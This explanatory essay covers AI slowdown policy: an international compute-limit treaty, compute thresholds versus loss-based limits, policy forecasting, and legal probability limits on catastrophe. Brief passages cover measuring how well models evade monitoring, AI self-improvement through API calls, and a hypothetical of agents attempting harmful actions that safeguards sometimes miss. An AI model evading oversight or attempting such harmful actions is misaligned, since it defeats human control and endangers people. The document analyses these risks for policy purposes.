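*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI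 systems, including those trained above the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which the team estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how people use them. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach the upper limit in

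10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

They would reach the lower limit in 18 days. A secret cluster of 160 chips, costing about $5 million, would reach the upper limit in six months, so inspectors would have to find fairly small sites. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Verifying this ban would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which seems much harder than counting chips.

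Scher and colleagues use forecasts of risk to justify their proposed treaty, but not to set its limit on training. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since industries such as nuclear power take strict measures against far smaller risks. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and someone who put the risk of extinction at 3% or 30% could choose the same one.

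They acknowledge that the treaty would have substantial drawbacks. It would mean giving up the US lead and benefits from better AI, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist.

### The case against slowing down

In September 2026, Trump rejected calls to slow AI down, citing the US lead over China and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also accepted that "we can put guardrails" on the technology, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). RANE argues that even the administration's limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

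The argument about China is strong against a pause by the United States alone, but weaker against a joint one. Scher and colleagues, who support a treaty, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped. The disagreement is about whether China would sign a treaty and whether inspectors could catch cheating. If China wouldn't sign or inspectors couldn't catch cheating, the case for a treaty would be much weaker.

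AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that government licensing can protect established companies from new competitors. It argues instead for standards that practitioners develop and revise through experience. This approach works well when mistakes are small enough to learn from. The argument for it would apply to most of a licensing office's daily work, but it is much less convincing for a catastrophe that people might not survive.

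The public favours slowing AI down more than the administration does. In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The wording matters, since the highest figure came from a question about stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated". The polls are not evidence of how large the risk is.

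### Computing power as a trigger

Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the amount of computing before training starts. The thresholds work less well if the same ability requires less computing every year. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take

10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

in two years, well under California's threshold and almost down to Europe's. In just over four years it would take about 10²⁴, which is far below Europe's threshold and down to the treaty's limit.

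In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the advice more credible.

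Lowering the threshold brings in more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Many of these will be unremarkable by then. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary models and still miss an unusually efficient one. Europe's rule partly allows for this, because the Commission can designate a smaller model and a developer can argue that a larger one doesn't belong in the class.

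The news is more serious for a treaty, which depends on finding every large cluster. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements verified through computing power. A reply cautioned that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Restricting chips alone would not solve the problem either. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 algorithmic improvements used in two well-known models and concluded that limits on computing alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow research on such improvements. Barnett also worked on the treaty, which may explain why it restricts research as well.

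One alternative is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A related figure, perplexity, is

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.5, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between four or five equally likely continuations. Each company would agree not to train models below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor them well enough.

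Kaplan welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but identified several drawbacks. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Anthropic's figures, reported by Radar Digital, show that three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe.

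Kaplan proposes combining tests of the finished model with measurements of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Anthropic has begun to publish some related figures, including how well people oversee its agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These measures relate more directly to the feared harm than a count of computing operations does, but only someone with access to the company can check them. A practical law could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers to inspect, and capability tests to decide what those developers must do.

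### Forecasting what a policy would achieve

Few forecasters have estimated how much a particular law would reduce the risk. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop to try. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that about 20 forecasters and subject experts worked from four scenarios for 2030. They forecast how likely a policy was, and how likely a dangerous development was with and without it. Five or six people answered a typical question, so one unusual opinion could shift the median considerably.

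The clearest result concerned language models that call themselves through an API (a connection that lets programs use a model) and improve the software around them. The participants gave this form of self-improvement a 90% chance without restrictions on such calls and 67% with them. They thought the restrictions had a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027. The overall chance of self-improvement was therefore

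0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90% ≈ 88%

If campaigners could raise the policy's chance to 50%, the overall chance would fall to about 79%. The policy may not cause the whole difference, as with the expert panel's conditional forecasts. The question concerned self-improvement, which is only one step towards a catastrophe.

Government policy can be hard to forecast. Participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. Five months after the workshop, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Because the order lasted only 15 months, even a correct forecast that it would be issued would have been little help in predicting its effect.

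Participants also thought an AI accident would make governments more likely to act. They put the chance of US limits on training by 2025 at 30% after a moderate catastrophe and 10% without one. The rush of proposals after the incidents of 2026 is consistent with that view. Participants were pessimistic about diplomacy, giving a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 to make their large training runs transparent to each other.

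A new exercise would be more useful if it gave forecasters the text of a bill, such as the SAFE AI Act, and asked them to estimate separately how likely it is to pass, how well companies would comply, and how much compliance would reduce the risk. A legislator could then see whether to focus on winning votes, improving inspections or revising the rule.

### What a legal probability limit would need

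None of these laws, orders or bills sets a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe. The European code comes closest, because it requires companies to estimate the probability, but they can give the estimate in words and decide for themselves what is tolerable. California's law refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, which courts can interpret without choosing a number.

If a legislature limited the yearly chance of a catastrophe, as California law defines it, to 0.1% per developer, a company might submit an estimate of 0.05% while the regulator's experts estimated 0.5%. A judge would have no past cases to compare these estimates with and no accepted method for choosing between them. For such a limit to work, independent teams with the same evidence would first have to reach similar estimates, and the law would need a rule for when they don't, such as using the higher estimate.

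The estimates would also need more measured inputs. Imagine that a company's agents attempt a seriously harmful action 20 times a year, that its safeguards miss 1% of those attempts, and that one missed attempt in 1,000 injures more than 50 people. The expected number of catastrophes is

20 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0002 a year

An inspector can check the first number against incident logs and the second by planting several hundred violations. The third is still a judgement and could be wrong by a factor of 100. A law could already limit the first two, which would give companies a reason to collect the data needed for any later limit on the whole risk.
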